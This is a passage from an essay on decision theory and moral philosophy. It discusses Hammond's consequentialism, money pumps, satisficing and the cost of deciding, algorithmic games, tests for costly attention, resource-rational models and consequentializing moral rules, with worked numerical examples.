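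Hammond wants to define consequences broadly. According to a summary that a language model wrote and Hammond reportedly approved, his 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, counts everything that ought to affect a decision as a consequence, including regret, sunk costs and the decision process itself. In the 1992 paper he disagrees with Sen, who thinks that judging acts by their consequences can leave something out even when consequences are defined as broadly as possible. Hammond would broaden the definition further to include whatever was missing. He concedes that this makes consequentialism a tautology, which has meaning only once we specify a domain of consequences, and he would rather argue about what belongs in that domain.

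Whether the toss matters seems the right thing to argue about, but leaving that question open weakens Hammond's result. If the treat is all that matters, the mother has to satisfy independence. If the toss matters too, the theorem gives her no reason to value a child winning the treat in a toss the same as a child simply being given it. She can accept all of Hammond's mathematics and still choose either way, depending on whether she thinks the toss matters.

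### Why not toss the coin again?

Machina kept the plain outcomes and rejected the assumption that only the rest of the decision tree matters. In his story, Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks his mother to toss again, reminding her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. If she ignores the earlier toss, his argument works, and it will work again after every toss he loses. The mother replies that Benjamin has had his chance. In Machina's view, someone who doesn't maximize expected utility has no reason to treat a risk she has already run as though it had never existed.

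We can check this with the value of √x for a chance x. After the coin has landed heads, her options give the children these chances, measured from before the first toss:

| After heads | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Abigail the treat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |
| Give Benjamin the treat | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

She should keep to the result of the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson answer the puzzle in much the same way, pointing out that a second toss would favour the child who lost the first.

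Keeping to the result of a fair method can be wasteful. For example, a decision-maker can give one person the whole of a good, or toss a coin between two others and lose a small part of it. She prefers the toss because it's fairer. But once the coin has landed, only one of the two can get the good, and she would waste less by giving it to the first person instead. If she foresees that she will think this way, tossing the coin seems pointless.

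Bradley and Stefánsson reply that by switching she would destroy the benefit the two people got from having a chance. This is convincing if they had a real chance only because she was going to keep to the result. It is less convincing if a chance is something they enjoyed before the toss and have now used up, since she can't take that away afterwards. They also show two ways to model the reply. If the outcomes include only the good, she violates Hammond's kind of consequentialism by acting on something in the past. If the outcomes also include the chances, she satisfies it, at least formally.

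The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to a different part of Hammond's argument. Hammond treats a choice that comes after a chance event as equivalent to choosing a plan before it. Levi denies this because, at the start, a person controls only her first step. She can predict her later choices but can't make them yet. If he is right, the two trees in Hammond's proof needn't lead to the same result, even if the consequences are only money. His objection is therefore useful to someone who doubts independence but doesn't want to describe outcomes more finely. Levi also rejects the idea that a rational person must have a complete ranking.

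### Money pumps

A more popular argument for the axioms is that people who violate them will lose money. *On The Independence Axiom* gives the standard version, in which anyone who notices the inconsistency can turn the violator into a money pump. The violator accepts a series of trades that each look good to her, and ends up worse off than if she had refused them all.

Suppose somebody prefers option D to option C in the Allais problem, but also prefers a certain million to ten chances in eleven of five million. She starts with C, which pays a million on tickets 1 to 11, and pays a dealer $1,000 to exchange it for D. The dealer then draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets nothing and has lost $1,000. If it isn't, she now has ten chances in eleven of five million, and she pays the dealer another $1,000 to exchange them for a certain million. Whichever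 ticket he drew, she is $1,000 or $2,000 poorer than if she had kept C.

A regret term explains why she makes the second trade, since she would hate to give up a certain million and then get nothing, but it doesn't protect her. She can protect herself by looking ahead. If she sees that she would trade back, she can refuse the first trade and keep C, or make it and resolve to keep D whatever the dealer offers. Someone who violates independence can do either without describing her outcomes more finely. If she refuses, though, she gives up what she preferred before the draw, which was to get D and keep it.

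If she does make both trades, a defender can still say that she valued the path. Perhaps she enjoys trading with the dealer, as the restaurant customer with the pizzas may have enjoyed making the waiter run. This excuse works for every money pump. A pump is supposed to leave someone with what she had at the start and less money, but if the path is part of the outcome, she never gets back what she had at the start.

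So an agent can always avoid counting as exploited by a money pump, but she still loses the money. The argument from exploitation was meant to give everybody a reason to obey the axioms, whatever they wanted. But once any path can have a value, we have to know what somebody wants before we can say that she has been exploited, so the argument applies only to people who care about where they end up and not how they got there.

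*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this with a dilemma about attitudes to risk. If someone values certain kinds of gamble for their own sake, counting her winnings isn't enough to show that she did badly by her own standards. If she values gambles only for what they lead to, she can avoid the harmful trades by planning, without adopting preferences that satisfy independence. The second half of the dilemma assumes that she can make plans and keep to them, which people often can't do.

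The argument regains some force if we fix the value of the path in advance, as we did with Ana's method term. Suppose the restaurant customer says watching the waiter run is worth 3 cents to him each time. At 1 cent a swap, nobody is exploiting him. If the restaurant raises its price to 5 cents and he keeps swapping, he loses 2 cents each time by his own valuation.

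## The cost of deciding

A person has to choose a method before using it, and choosing also takes time and effort. Suppose Ana doesn't mind how she gets her loaf, so buying is better for her than baking by 4. If she tossed a coin to decide, she would lose 2 on average compared with buying. But an hour of thinking also costs her 2, because her neighbour would have paid her that much for bookkeeping. If she thinks for more than an hour, she would have done better to toss the coin, even if she reaches the right answer.

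### Good enough

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people usually examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, rather than looking for the best. He called this satisficing. The least a person would be content with is their aspiration level, which rises when they find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. Piper objected to this last part of the proposal.

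Many economists reply that a satisficer is optimising after all, once we count the cost of searching. Suppose Ana is selling her old oven. Each advertisement costs her 2 and brings one offer, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Compared with accepting an offer of r, one more advertisement has a (100 − r)/100 chance of bringing a better offer, which would be better by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore

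(100 − r)² / 200.

This equals 2 when r is 80, so Ana should turn down anything below 80 and accept anything above it. She'll then need five advertisements on average, sell at an average price of 90 and clear 80. If she accepted anything above 60, or held out for 90, she would clear only 75.

An optimiser who counts search costs therefore acts just like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. If Ana settles for 60 instead, the formula gives a search cost of 8, and an economist can say that each advertisement costs her 2 in money and 6 in nuisance. Like the LessWrong commenter, the economist has added a term just large enough to explain where she stopped. We can test this explanation if the nuisance stays the same. If she sells a piano in the same way, with offers between 0 and 200, she should hold out for about 143. If she would take 110, the search cost can't be 8 in both cases.

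Simon's seller also differs from the optimiser in how she gets to her number. She may have no idea how offers are distributed, and aim for 60 because a friend got 60. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, separates the cost of solving a well-defined problem from the cost of setting it up, which includes finding out what the options are. The formula for the oven covers neither cost. Mongin also explains that Simon regarded optimising and satisficing as two models of rational choice, and thought that the circumstances determine which is more rational. In his later work, Simon judged a decision by how well the person had deliberated, and two people can deliberate well and still reach different conclusions.

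Sen suggested a third reading in his 1997 paper. An option is best if it ranks at least as high as every alternative, and maximal if it doesn't rank below any of them. These differ when somebody hasn't ranked all her options. If Ana likes both rye and sourdough better than white bread but has never compared them with each other, neither is best, but both are maximal. She can bake the rye without comparing the two, and we don't need to invent a cost of comparing them.

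Sen's reading applies to someone who can see her options and leaves some of them unranked. The sale of the oven is a different case, because Ana would rank an offer of 95 above one of 80. She stops at 80 because she doesn't expect the next offer to be enough better.

### How much to think about thinking

Ana also has to work out that she should stop at 80, and that takes thought. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) opens with a 1967 passage in which Savage noticed this difficulty. If you bet on a remote digit of π, expected utility theory requires you to calculate the digit, even if this costs more than you could win. Savage asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would lead to paradox.

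Deciding whether more thinking is worthwhile means weighing its cost against its benefit, and that weighing is itself thinking, with its own costs and benefits. If we should optimise how we decide, we should also optimise how we decide how to decide, and so on forever.

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that such a regress refuted any theory on which intelligent action has to follow intelligent planning. Mongin disagrees, because some regresses are harmless. For example, game theorists often assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, and they can define this assumption without an infinite list. For decisions, Mongin calls a regress harmless if the recommendation stops changing after some level, and vicious if it never does.

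Mongin argues that optimising can lead to a vicious regress, using a model adapted from Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. A firm has to decide how much to produce at each wage e it might have to pay. If U is its profit, the best rule r₁ picks the output d with the highest U(e, d) for each wage. But the firm has to pay programmers to work out the rule. At the second level, it therefore looks for the rule r with the highest

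U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r),

where C₁ is the cost of programming r. The firm also has to pay for this second calculation, and it counts that cost only at the third level.

Suppose the wage can be low or high, and the most profitable output is 100 tonnes at the low wage and 60 at the high one. Suppose also that rules with more distinct decisions cost more to program.

1. Before counting the programmers, the best rule is "100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high".
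2. At the low wage, "always 100" leads to the same output and costs less to program. At the high wage, the same is true of "always 60".
3. The firm's second-level rule is therefore "use *always 100* if the wage is low and *always 60* if it is high". This rule also contains two decisions.
4. At the third level, the firm can save money by replacing it with a rule that contains only one, and the same happens at every later level.

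Mongin proves that if more varied rules cost more, the regress never settles unless the original rule gave the same output at every wage. He concludes that optimising can be positively irrational.

This example is weaker than it looks. If all the single-output rules cost the same, the firm produces 100 tonnes at the low wage and 60 at the high one, and each added level changes only the rule behind the output. Output could change too if some of these rules cost more than others, but then we'd need to know the costs. Mongin also concedes that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

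Mongin uses an analogy to explain why someone who follows a principle of choice should also apply it in a way the principle permits. A person who tries to bring about tolerance by killing the intolerant undermines her own end by the way she pursues it. The same demand arguably applies to every principle, since a satisficer also has to decide how to satisfice, but she can probably stop sooner. Her way of choosing only has to be good enough, and she can conclude that it is if it has served her well, whereas an optimiser has to know that no other way would have been better.

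### A model with nothing left out

Lipman treats the regress as a problem for the modeler, not as a series of steps a person has to go through. In his example, you get $100 if you choose option 0. If you choose option 1, you get nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You can see the number, so in a sense you have all the information you need, but you don't know everything that follows from what you know. Lipman therefore lets you treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible.

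Suppose you think the number is prime with probability 0.4. Option 1 is then worth $120. If you could find out for certain, you'd expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 200 = $160, so a calculation is worth up to $40 to you. But your calculator may not be able to handle 500 digits. If it has a half chance of working and an attempt costs $10 either way, trying it is worth

0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 120 − 10 = $130.

You could also check the manual first. Half the time this would save you $10, so it's worth doing if it costs less than $5. But you may not know how long the manual will take to read, and there may be a way to find out.

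Each way of reducing your uncertainty is a new option, and you may be uncertain about that option too. Call the original actions D₀, the procedures for choosing among them D₁, the procedures for choosing among those D₂, and so on. Lipman wants a set of options D for which

D = D(S),

where S covers everything you are uncertain about in D, and D(S) contains every procedure for investigating S. A model with this set leaves out nothing you could do to decide better, so we have no further level to add.

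Lipman finds that the sequence D₀, D₁, D₂, … leads to such a set if each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on at most a fixed, finite number of aspects of your uncertainty, and if there is a limit on how many steps a procedure can take.

Without these conditions, the sequence can miss something. For example, a procedure might investigate a question from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on forever. It doesn't belong to any level, because for every level it uses questions from a higher one, but it becomes available once we put all the levels together. Lipman then adds more levels after the infinite sequence, and more after those. He proves that this process eventually reaches a complete set, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of your uncertainty one calculation can use.

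Mongin's firm worked out the cost of each calculation only at the next level. Lipman includes the cost of a procedure's calculations in the value of the procedure, and lets you be unsure how high that cost is. His result answers Savage by showing that we can count the cost of thinking without contradicting ourselves. It doesn't show that anyone could search the complete set for the best procedure. Lipman assumes that people choose whatever they perceive to be best, because he can't see what else, apart from whim, would explain their behaviour. Piper's Sylvester, who writes poetry against his own judgment, would be a counterexample.

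### Paying to be unpredictable

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) starts with a bet that also depends on whether a number is prime. You get $2 for a correct answer, lose $1,000 for a wrong one, and get $1 if you decline to answer. According to standard game theory, you should work out the answer, however long the number is. But most people would take the $1 once the number was long enough, because the calculation wouldn't be worth the extra dollar.

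In Halpern and Pass's games, each player chooses a machine, which is a program that takes in the player's private information and produces a move. A player's utility is

uᵢ(t, a, c),

where t is the players' information, a is their moves and c is the complexity of their machines. Complexity can stand for running time, memory or anything else that makes a program costly to use. It is a method term, since two machines that make the same move can have different utilities.

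In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If computing is free, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone), in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Now suppose a machine that always makes the same move costs 1, and a machine that randomises costs 2.

If your opponent chooses each move with probability 1/3, you break even on average whatever you do. Randomising gives you 0 − 2 = −2, and always playing rock gives you 0 − 1 = −1, so you switch to rock. You never have a reason to randomise, because a mixture of moves can't do better on average than the best move in it, and playing that move every time costs 1 less. The same is true of your opponent, so neither of you randomises in equilibrium. But if you always play rock, she will always play paper. You will then want to switch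 to scissors, and she will want to switch to rock, so the game has no equilibrium.

As long as the three fixed machines cost the same, any extra cost for a randomising machine removes the equilibrium, so this method term changes what the theory predicts. Adding the same amount to the cost of every machine has no effect.

If randomising is free, an equilibrium exists again, and *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) summarises the result as saying that these games then always have one. But it isn't enough to make only the first 10,000 steps of a calculation free. A machine that tosses at most T fair coins has 2ᵀ equally likely sequences of tosses, which can't be split equally among three moves. You could toss two coins, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. Each move then has the same chance,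 but the process might never end. If you stop after 10,000 tosses and play rock, you'll be extremely close to the right probabilities. Neither player could then gain more than a tiny amount by switching, so for practical purposes this is probably as good as an equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass point out that the best players in rock-paper-scissors tournaments don't randomise evenly, and they attribute this to the difficulty of doing so. Another, simpler reason may be that a player who randomises evenly can't expect to beat anybody.

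They also use their games to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. When they play a known number of rounds and computing doesn't lower their payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time, but people often cooperate in experiments.

Suppose both players use tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Your best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when nobody can retaliate, which gains you 5 − 3 = 2. But you have to keep count to know which round is the last. If the game has 50 rounds and you value each round 10 per cent less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 to you at the start. If keeping count costs more than this, you do better by sticking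 to tit for tat. If this explanation is right, people should defect at the end more often in short games, or when a screen displays the round number.

Costs of this kind can also explain too much. Halpern and Pass show that for any strategies that machines could carry out, we can make each agent's strategy the best one for that agent by assigning very high costs to all the others. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't restrict behaviour until we assume particular costs, such as a cost for using memory. They add that people do stick to strategies they know aren't the best because switching is a nuisance, one similar to Leibenstein's inertial cost.

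The players also lose no utility in finding out which machine is best, because Halpern and Pass assume that they already know, perhaps from long experience. The regress therefore never starts. The bet on the prime number shows how much this assumption matters. For every number, some machine prints the right answer without calculating anything, so running it takes almost no computation. If we told a player the number and assumed that she knew her best machine, she'd win every time, because the only difficulty in the bet is finding that machine.

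### Testing for costly attention

Attention is often the main cost of deciding. A shopper who misses a lower price may be careless, or she may have sensibly decided that comparing prices wasn't worth the effort. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) notes that ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) examines which patterns of mistakes are consistent with someone weighing the cost of information against its benefit.

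To run the test, an experimenter needs to know the true state of the world each time, how likely each state was beforehand, and what each option is worth in each state, as well as what the person chose. For instance, she might show someone screens of red and blue dots, ask which colour has more, and record how often he says "red" when red is right and when blue is right.

The first condition is called *no improving action switches*. Take all the occasions on which he chose option a. He must not have been able to do better by choosing some other option b on every one of them:

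Σ μ(ω) P(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

Here μ(ω) is the probability of state ω, P(a | ω) is how often he chooses a in that state, and the sum covers all the states. Suppose he gets 20 for correctly saying "red" and 5 for correctly saying "blue", and when he says "blue" he is right 70 per cent of the time. Those answers earn him 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average, but saying "red" each time would have earned him 0.3 × 20 = 6. A cost of attention can't justify saying "blue", because he had already incurred that cost when he answered.

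The second condition is called *no improving attention cycles*, and it compares different tasks. Let G(i, j) be the most he could expect to earn in task i, before subtracting any cost of attention, if he used the information he gathered in task j. For any series of tasks, he must not be able to raise his total earnings by passing the information around:

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(n, n) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 3) + … + G(n, 1).

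Caplin and Dean's theorem is that some cost of information explains a person's choices if and only if those choices meet two conditions. The first is that he could not expect to earn more by replacing one action with another every time he chose it in a given decision problem. The second is that he could not expect to earn more in total by reassigning the information he gathered among the problems he faced. Reassigning it leaves the total cost of attention unchanged, because he gathers the same information overall. If his earnings would rise, he paid attention in the wrong places.

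Suppose red and blue are equally likely to be right, and a correct answer pays 5 in one task and 20 in another. Someone is right 80 per cent of the time in the first task and 70 per cent in the second, whichever colour is right. He earns

0.8 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 18.

If he swapped the two levels of accuracy, he would earn

0.7 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 19.5.

He breaks the second condition, as we can also see directly from the costs. Let k be the extra cost of the attention needed to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70. In the first task he accepted this cost for an extra 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so k is at most 0.5. In the second he didn't accept it for an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2, so k would also have to be at least 2, which is impossible.

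If he had been more accurate in the task that paid 20, he would have met the condition, and we'd know that k lies between 0.5 and 2. His choices would then put bounds on the cost of attention, just as Ana's put bounds on her method term. He fails the test as long as he prefers 20 to 5, even if 20 is worth less than four times as much to him as 5.

In tasks like these, the second condition requires only that accuracy never falls when the prize rises. This is easy to satisfy with two prizes, but with five prizes and five different levels of accuracy, only one of the 120 possible orders satisfies it. Someone whose effort always reduced the reward by the same proportion, as in the N-back experiment, would aim for the same accuracy every time and would also satisfy the condition.

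A defender could still explain why the person did worse for 20. Perhaps he was tired by then, or the larger prize made him nervous, so that attention cost him more in the second task. Like our test of Ana's method term, the theorem assumes that the cost stays the same from one task to the next. An experimenter can deal with tiredness by presenting the tasks in random order. Nervousness is harder to deal with because the larger prize causes it, but a theory that includes it should predict how much worse people will do for 40.

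### Do resource-rational models choose their costs to fit?

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain many of the errors people make. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. A researcher states the problem some part of the mind has to solve, and assumes which mental operations are available and what each one costs. She then works out the best way to use them and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she revises her assumptions and tries again.

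Critics worry about the last step because the researcher can change both the costs and the list of operations, which gives her more freedom than someone who only adds a method term. If people ignore a simple and accurate strategy, she can assign it a high cost or leave it off the list. We could then describe nearly any error as the best use of a limited mind.

A modeler can still make predictions with this approach if she holds her assumptions fixed while the incentives change. One example is anchoring, in which people start from an initial guess and don't move far enough from it. Suppose someone's initial guess is off by 64 and each adjustment halves the error. If each unit of error costs 1 and each adjustment costs 5, the first three adjustments save 32, 16 and 8. The fourth would save only 4, so they stop with an error of 8. If adjustments cost 10, they stop sooner, with an error of 16.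 If adjustments still cost 5 but errors cost twice as much, they stop with an error of 4.

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, varied the costs of time and error separately. As predicted, people adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more. This is hard to explain if anchoring is a fixed flaw unaffected by costs. But it doesn't show that people make the best possible number of adjustments, since someone who always stopped one step too early would show the same pattern. To test that, a researcher would have to measure what an adjustment costs in one task and use that figure, unchanged, to predict how far people adjust in another.

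## Moral rules written as utility terms

So far, Ana's method terms have stood for things she enjoys or minds. People also reject methods because they think them wrong. Suppose Abe has promised to help a friend move house, and then finds something slightly more useful to do that afternoon. If he helps his friend anyway, we could say that his utility function has a negative term for breaking a promise. Philosophers do the same with whole moral theories, and call it consequentializing.

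To consequentialize a theory, we look for a ranking of outcomes such that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes. James Dreier, whose test we applied to Maurice, gave a simple recipe in 1993, which Brown quotes in *Consequentialize This* (2011). We take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we call a broken promise a bad consequence. The outcome then has to be comprehensive in Sen's sense, and Brown takes it to be the entire world as it would be if the person acted that way. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that we can do this for any plausible theory.

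### Whose promise, and when

The obvious ranking of outcomes, which counts every broken promise as −10, can favor breaking a promise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If the three promises matter equally, the outcome where Abe breaks his promise scores −10 and the outcome where he keeps it scores −20, but most people think he should keep it.

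Sen suggested in the early 1980s that the ranking could depend on who is evaluating the outcomes. Abe could count his own breach as −10 and anyone else's as −3:

| | Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach counts −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Abe's breach counts −10, others' count −3 | −6 | −10 |

Bert's ranking would instead assign the −10 to Bert's breaking his own promise. A bystander who has promised nothing can count each of the three breaches as −3 and hope that Abe breaks his promise.

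The ranking also has to depend on the time. Suppose Abe knows that if he helps his friend tonight, he'll be in such a bad mood tomorrow that he will break two other promises, although he could keep them. If each of his own breaches counts −10, he should break tonight's promise. But on a strict reading of the rule, he shouldn't break a promise even to reduce the number he breaks himself. To get this result, we need something like

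u(Abe, today) = −10 × (promises Abe breaks today) − 3 × (all other broken promises),

which gives −6 for keeping tonight's promise and −10 for breaking it. Tomorrow the −10 will apply to tomorrow's promises.

The difference between people is easier to justify than the difference between days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Abe is specially responsible for his own promises but not for Bert's. But he is just as responsible for the promises he will break tomorrow as for those he breaks today. A better reason for the difference between days may be Levi's point that people control only their next step and can only predict the later ones.

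In decision theory, rankings often differ between people. Ana likes kneading, so she has a reason to bake that her neighbour lacks. Such differences are more controversial in ethics, where many philosophers expect "better" to mean the same for everyone. Pettit (2024), for instance, defines consequentialism in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* as a theory that ranks options from a neutral perspective, which excludes Abe's ranking. Others deny that a rule like Abe's needs relative values. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, proposes that everyone can share the same values but assess outcomes in the first person, so that "I break my promise" counts as worse than "someone breaks his promise". Abe still gives his own breach more weight than Bert's, so this disagreement is about where the weight comes from.

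### Constraints and weights

If Abe's utility function gives −10 for breaking his own promise and −3 for each promise broken by someone else, he should break his promise when doing so would prevent four breaches by other people, since keeping it would score −12. That seems reasonable for a promise to carry boxes. But some people think that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they would prevent any number of similar acts.

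Brown uses a contrast that Robert Nozick drew in 1974. Under what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", we should minimise violations of rights, so we should kill one innocent person if somebody else would otherwise kill two. If rights are instead side constraints, they limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, describes the difference in terms of weighing. If Abe's rule is a weight, he compares what he could achieve by breaking his promise with what he could achieve by keeping it. If it is a side constraint, he rules out the forbidden options and compares only the rest.

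We can still imitate a side constraint with a ranking. Dreier suggests giving promise-breaking lexical priority, so Abe first compares how many promises he would break and considers anything else only if there is a tie. Ordinary numbers can also keep him from breaking a promise to prevent other people from breaking theirs. Suppose n breaches by others count −9n/(n + 1) in total. Two count −6, as before, and a hundred count about −8.9, but no number of them is as bad as Abe's own breach at −10.

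These numbers have an odd implication when Abe is unsure whether leaving early would break his promise. An even chance of breaking it scores −5, so he should leave early to prevent two certain breaches by others. Somebody who accepts the rule might well disagree. Many sets of numbers reproduce a rule when we know what each act will lead to, but they can lead to different choices when the outcomes are uncertain.

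### Theories that no ranking fits

An absolute rule can also forbid every option. Suppose Abe has carelessly promised two people to be in different places at noon. If he must never break a promise, whatever he does is wrong. If we instead assign a utility to each of finitely many outcomes, at least one outcome has the highest utility, so at least one act is right. This holds even if breaking either promise has a utility of −∞, because the two acts then tie and both are right.

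Brown uses cases like this to show that we can't consequentialize every theory. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes such that, from every menu, people may choose whatever ranks highest and nothing else. Let Rᵢ(A) be the options that a theory permits person i to choose from a menu A. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

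- *Agent neutrality*: the theory permits the same options to everyone who faces the same menu, so Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A).
- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if the theory permits x but not y from one menu, it never permits y from a menu that also contains x.

Dominance is the weak axiom of revealed preference applied to what a theory permits instead of what a person is willing to take. Sen's guest, who won't take the last mango, therefore follows a rule that violates dominance.

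To derive a ranking from the conditions, let x rank at least as high as y if the theory permits x when only x and y are available. Because there are no dilemmas, we can compare any two options. The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose the theory permits x against y and y against z, but doesn't permit x against z.

1. It must then permit z against x. By dominance, it can't permit x when all three are available.
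2. If it permitted y from all three, dominance would forbid x against y. But it permits x against y, so it can't permit y from all three.
3. If it permitted z from all three, dominance would forbid y against z, which it permits. So it can't permit z either.
4. It therefore permits nothing when all three are available, which is a dilemma.

Dominance fails for some ordinary moral views. Brown's examples include Ted Sider's theory, which lets people sacrifice their own interests. It permits an act if no alternative is better for everyone taken together, or if no alternative is better for everyone except the person acting. Suppose you and a stranger have equally bad headaches, and you have one aspirin. You may take it or give it away. If you could also fetch a packet and cure both of you, the theory would still permit you to give the stranger your only aspirin, because fetching the packet does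 no more for her. But it would forbid you to take the aspirin and leave her in pain. A single ranking would have to put giving above taking when the packet is available, and level with it when it isn't. We could split "taking the aspirin" into two outcomes, but that raises the same problem as Herb's shares.

Defenders of consequentializing have answered Brown's point about dilemmas in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dreier considers any theory with such dilemmas implausible. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other. But no utility function can represent such a ranking, and because Abe has only two options, each would have to be worse than the other.

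We could also leave the ranking incomplete. If Abe can't compare the two breaches, neither is best, and if only the best act is right, both are wrong. Qizilbash (2021), in *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, calls this a "moral gap" and notes that Sen would avoid it by accepting any option that isn't worse than another. Brown prefers this reading too. Suppose someone promises to show you a sight in Britain that is second to none and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If you can't say whether Stonehenge is more or less impressive, you can't complain, because Stonehenge isn't more impressive. On this reading, both of Abe's options are right, and the dilemma disappears again.

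Abe's rule about his own promises also violates agent neutrality. If either Abe or Bert must break a promise, Abe should choose the outcome in which Bert does, and Bert should choose the one in which Abe does. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person, such as "this world, from Abe's position". But nobody chooses whether to be Abe or Bert, so no choice depends on how we rank a world from Abe's position against a world from Bert's. Many rankings therefore fit the theory equally well, whereas Brown's definition requires exactly one. This is a good reason to deny that there is a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize, but Abe can still have a utility function, because it only has to rank outcomes from his own position. So the serious limits on a method term are dilemmas and dominance.

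### The skiers

Absolute rules raise a further problem when we don't know whether an act would break them. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) discusses a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him. If he is doing it on purpose, you may shoot him to defend them. But he might not know they are there, in which case shooting him would break an absolute rule you accept against intentionally killing the innocent.

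If killing an innocent person has a utility of −∞, so does any act that has some chance of killing one, and you may not shoot a man who has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being innocent. The rule could instead apply only when you are certain that he is innocent, but then it would hardly ever apply. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others are in danger of becoming either absurdly demanding or irrelevant. The remaining possibility is to apply the rule only above some threshold probability of innocence, which Huemer thinks leads to paradox.

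Say the rule forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 10 per cent. Two skiers on different slopes are about to set off separate avalanches, and each has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot the one on the left, and you may shoot the one on the right. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

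1 − 0.92² = 0.154,

or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers isn't another person with its own rights. Neither skier has more than an 8 per cent chance of being innocent, so you may shoot both. This seems right for the skiers, but a threshold for each person can't be the whole rule. Suppose a bomb is certain to kill one of 20 innocent people and is equally likely to kill any of them. Each faces a risk of only 5 per cent, and we still need some reason to forbid the bomb.

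The paradox doesn't arise if the weight is finite. Suppose each life saved counts 1 and killing an innocent person counts −30. Shooting one skier, who is innocent with probability p, is then worth 10 − 30p, so you should do it if p is below a third. Shooting both is worth 20 − 60p, which is positive in exactly the same cases. *In Dubious Battle* also rejects thresholds and treats the ethics of killing as part of a broader decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar consequentializes his own moral theory so that he can apply it to situations with imperfect information. But with a finite weight the rule is no longer absolute, so you should shoot a skier you are sure is innocent if that saves 31 people.

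A very precise side constraint can forbid the same acts as a weight in a utility function. Portmore describes one that forbids taking a chance n of murdering someone unless doing so saves at least n × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is guaranteed to save 499 people but has an even chance of killing a bystander, Aditya. She would need to save 500, so she may not spin it. A rule that counted a murder as 1,000 times as bad as losing a life would forbid the same spins, so the two rules could differ only in the reasons behind them.

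### Does the ranking explain anything?

The main objection to consequentializing is that it is a gimmick. Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, takes any theory T and defines a function over actions:

f(A) = 0 if T forbids A

f(A) = 1 if T doesn't forbid A

Anyone who follows T maximizes f, but we learn no more from f than from T, just as we learned nothing from the utility function that gave 1 to whatever the agent did. Nozick compares this with utility theory. Aristotle asked whether we do everything for the sake of one thing, and Nozick thinks "yes, utility" would not answer the question.

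The order of explanation also seems wrong. Two earlier philosophers, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, held that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking promises is wrong. Abe's −10 would then result from his rule, so he couldn't use it to justify the rule. Ana's dislike of the shop is different because she can dislike going there without thinking it wrong to buy bread.

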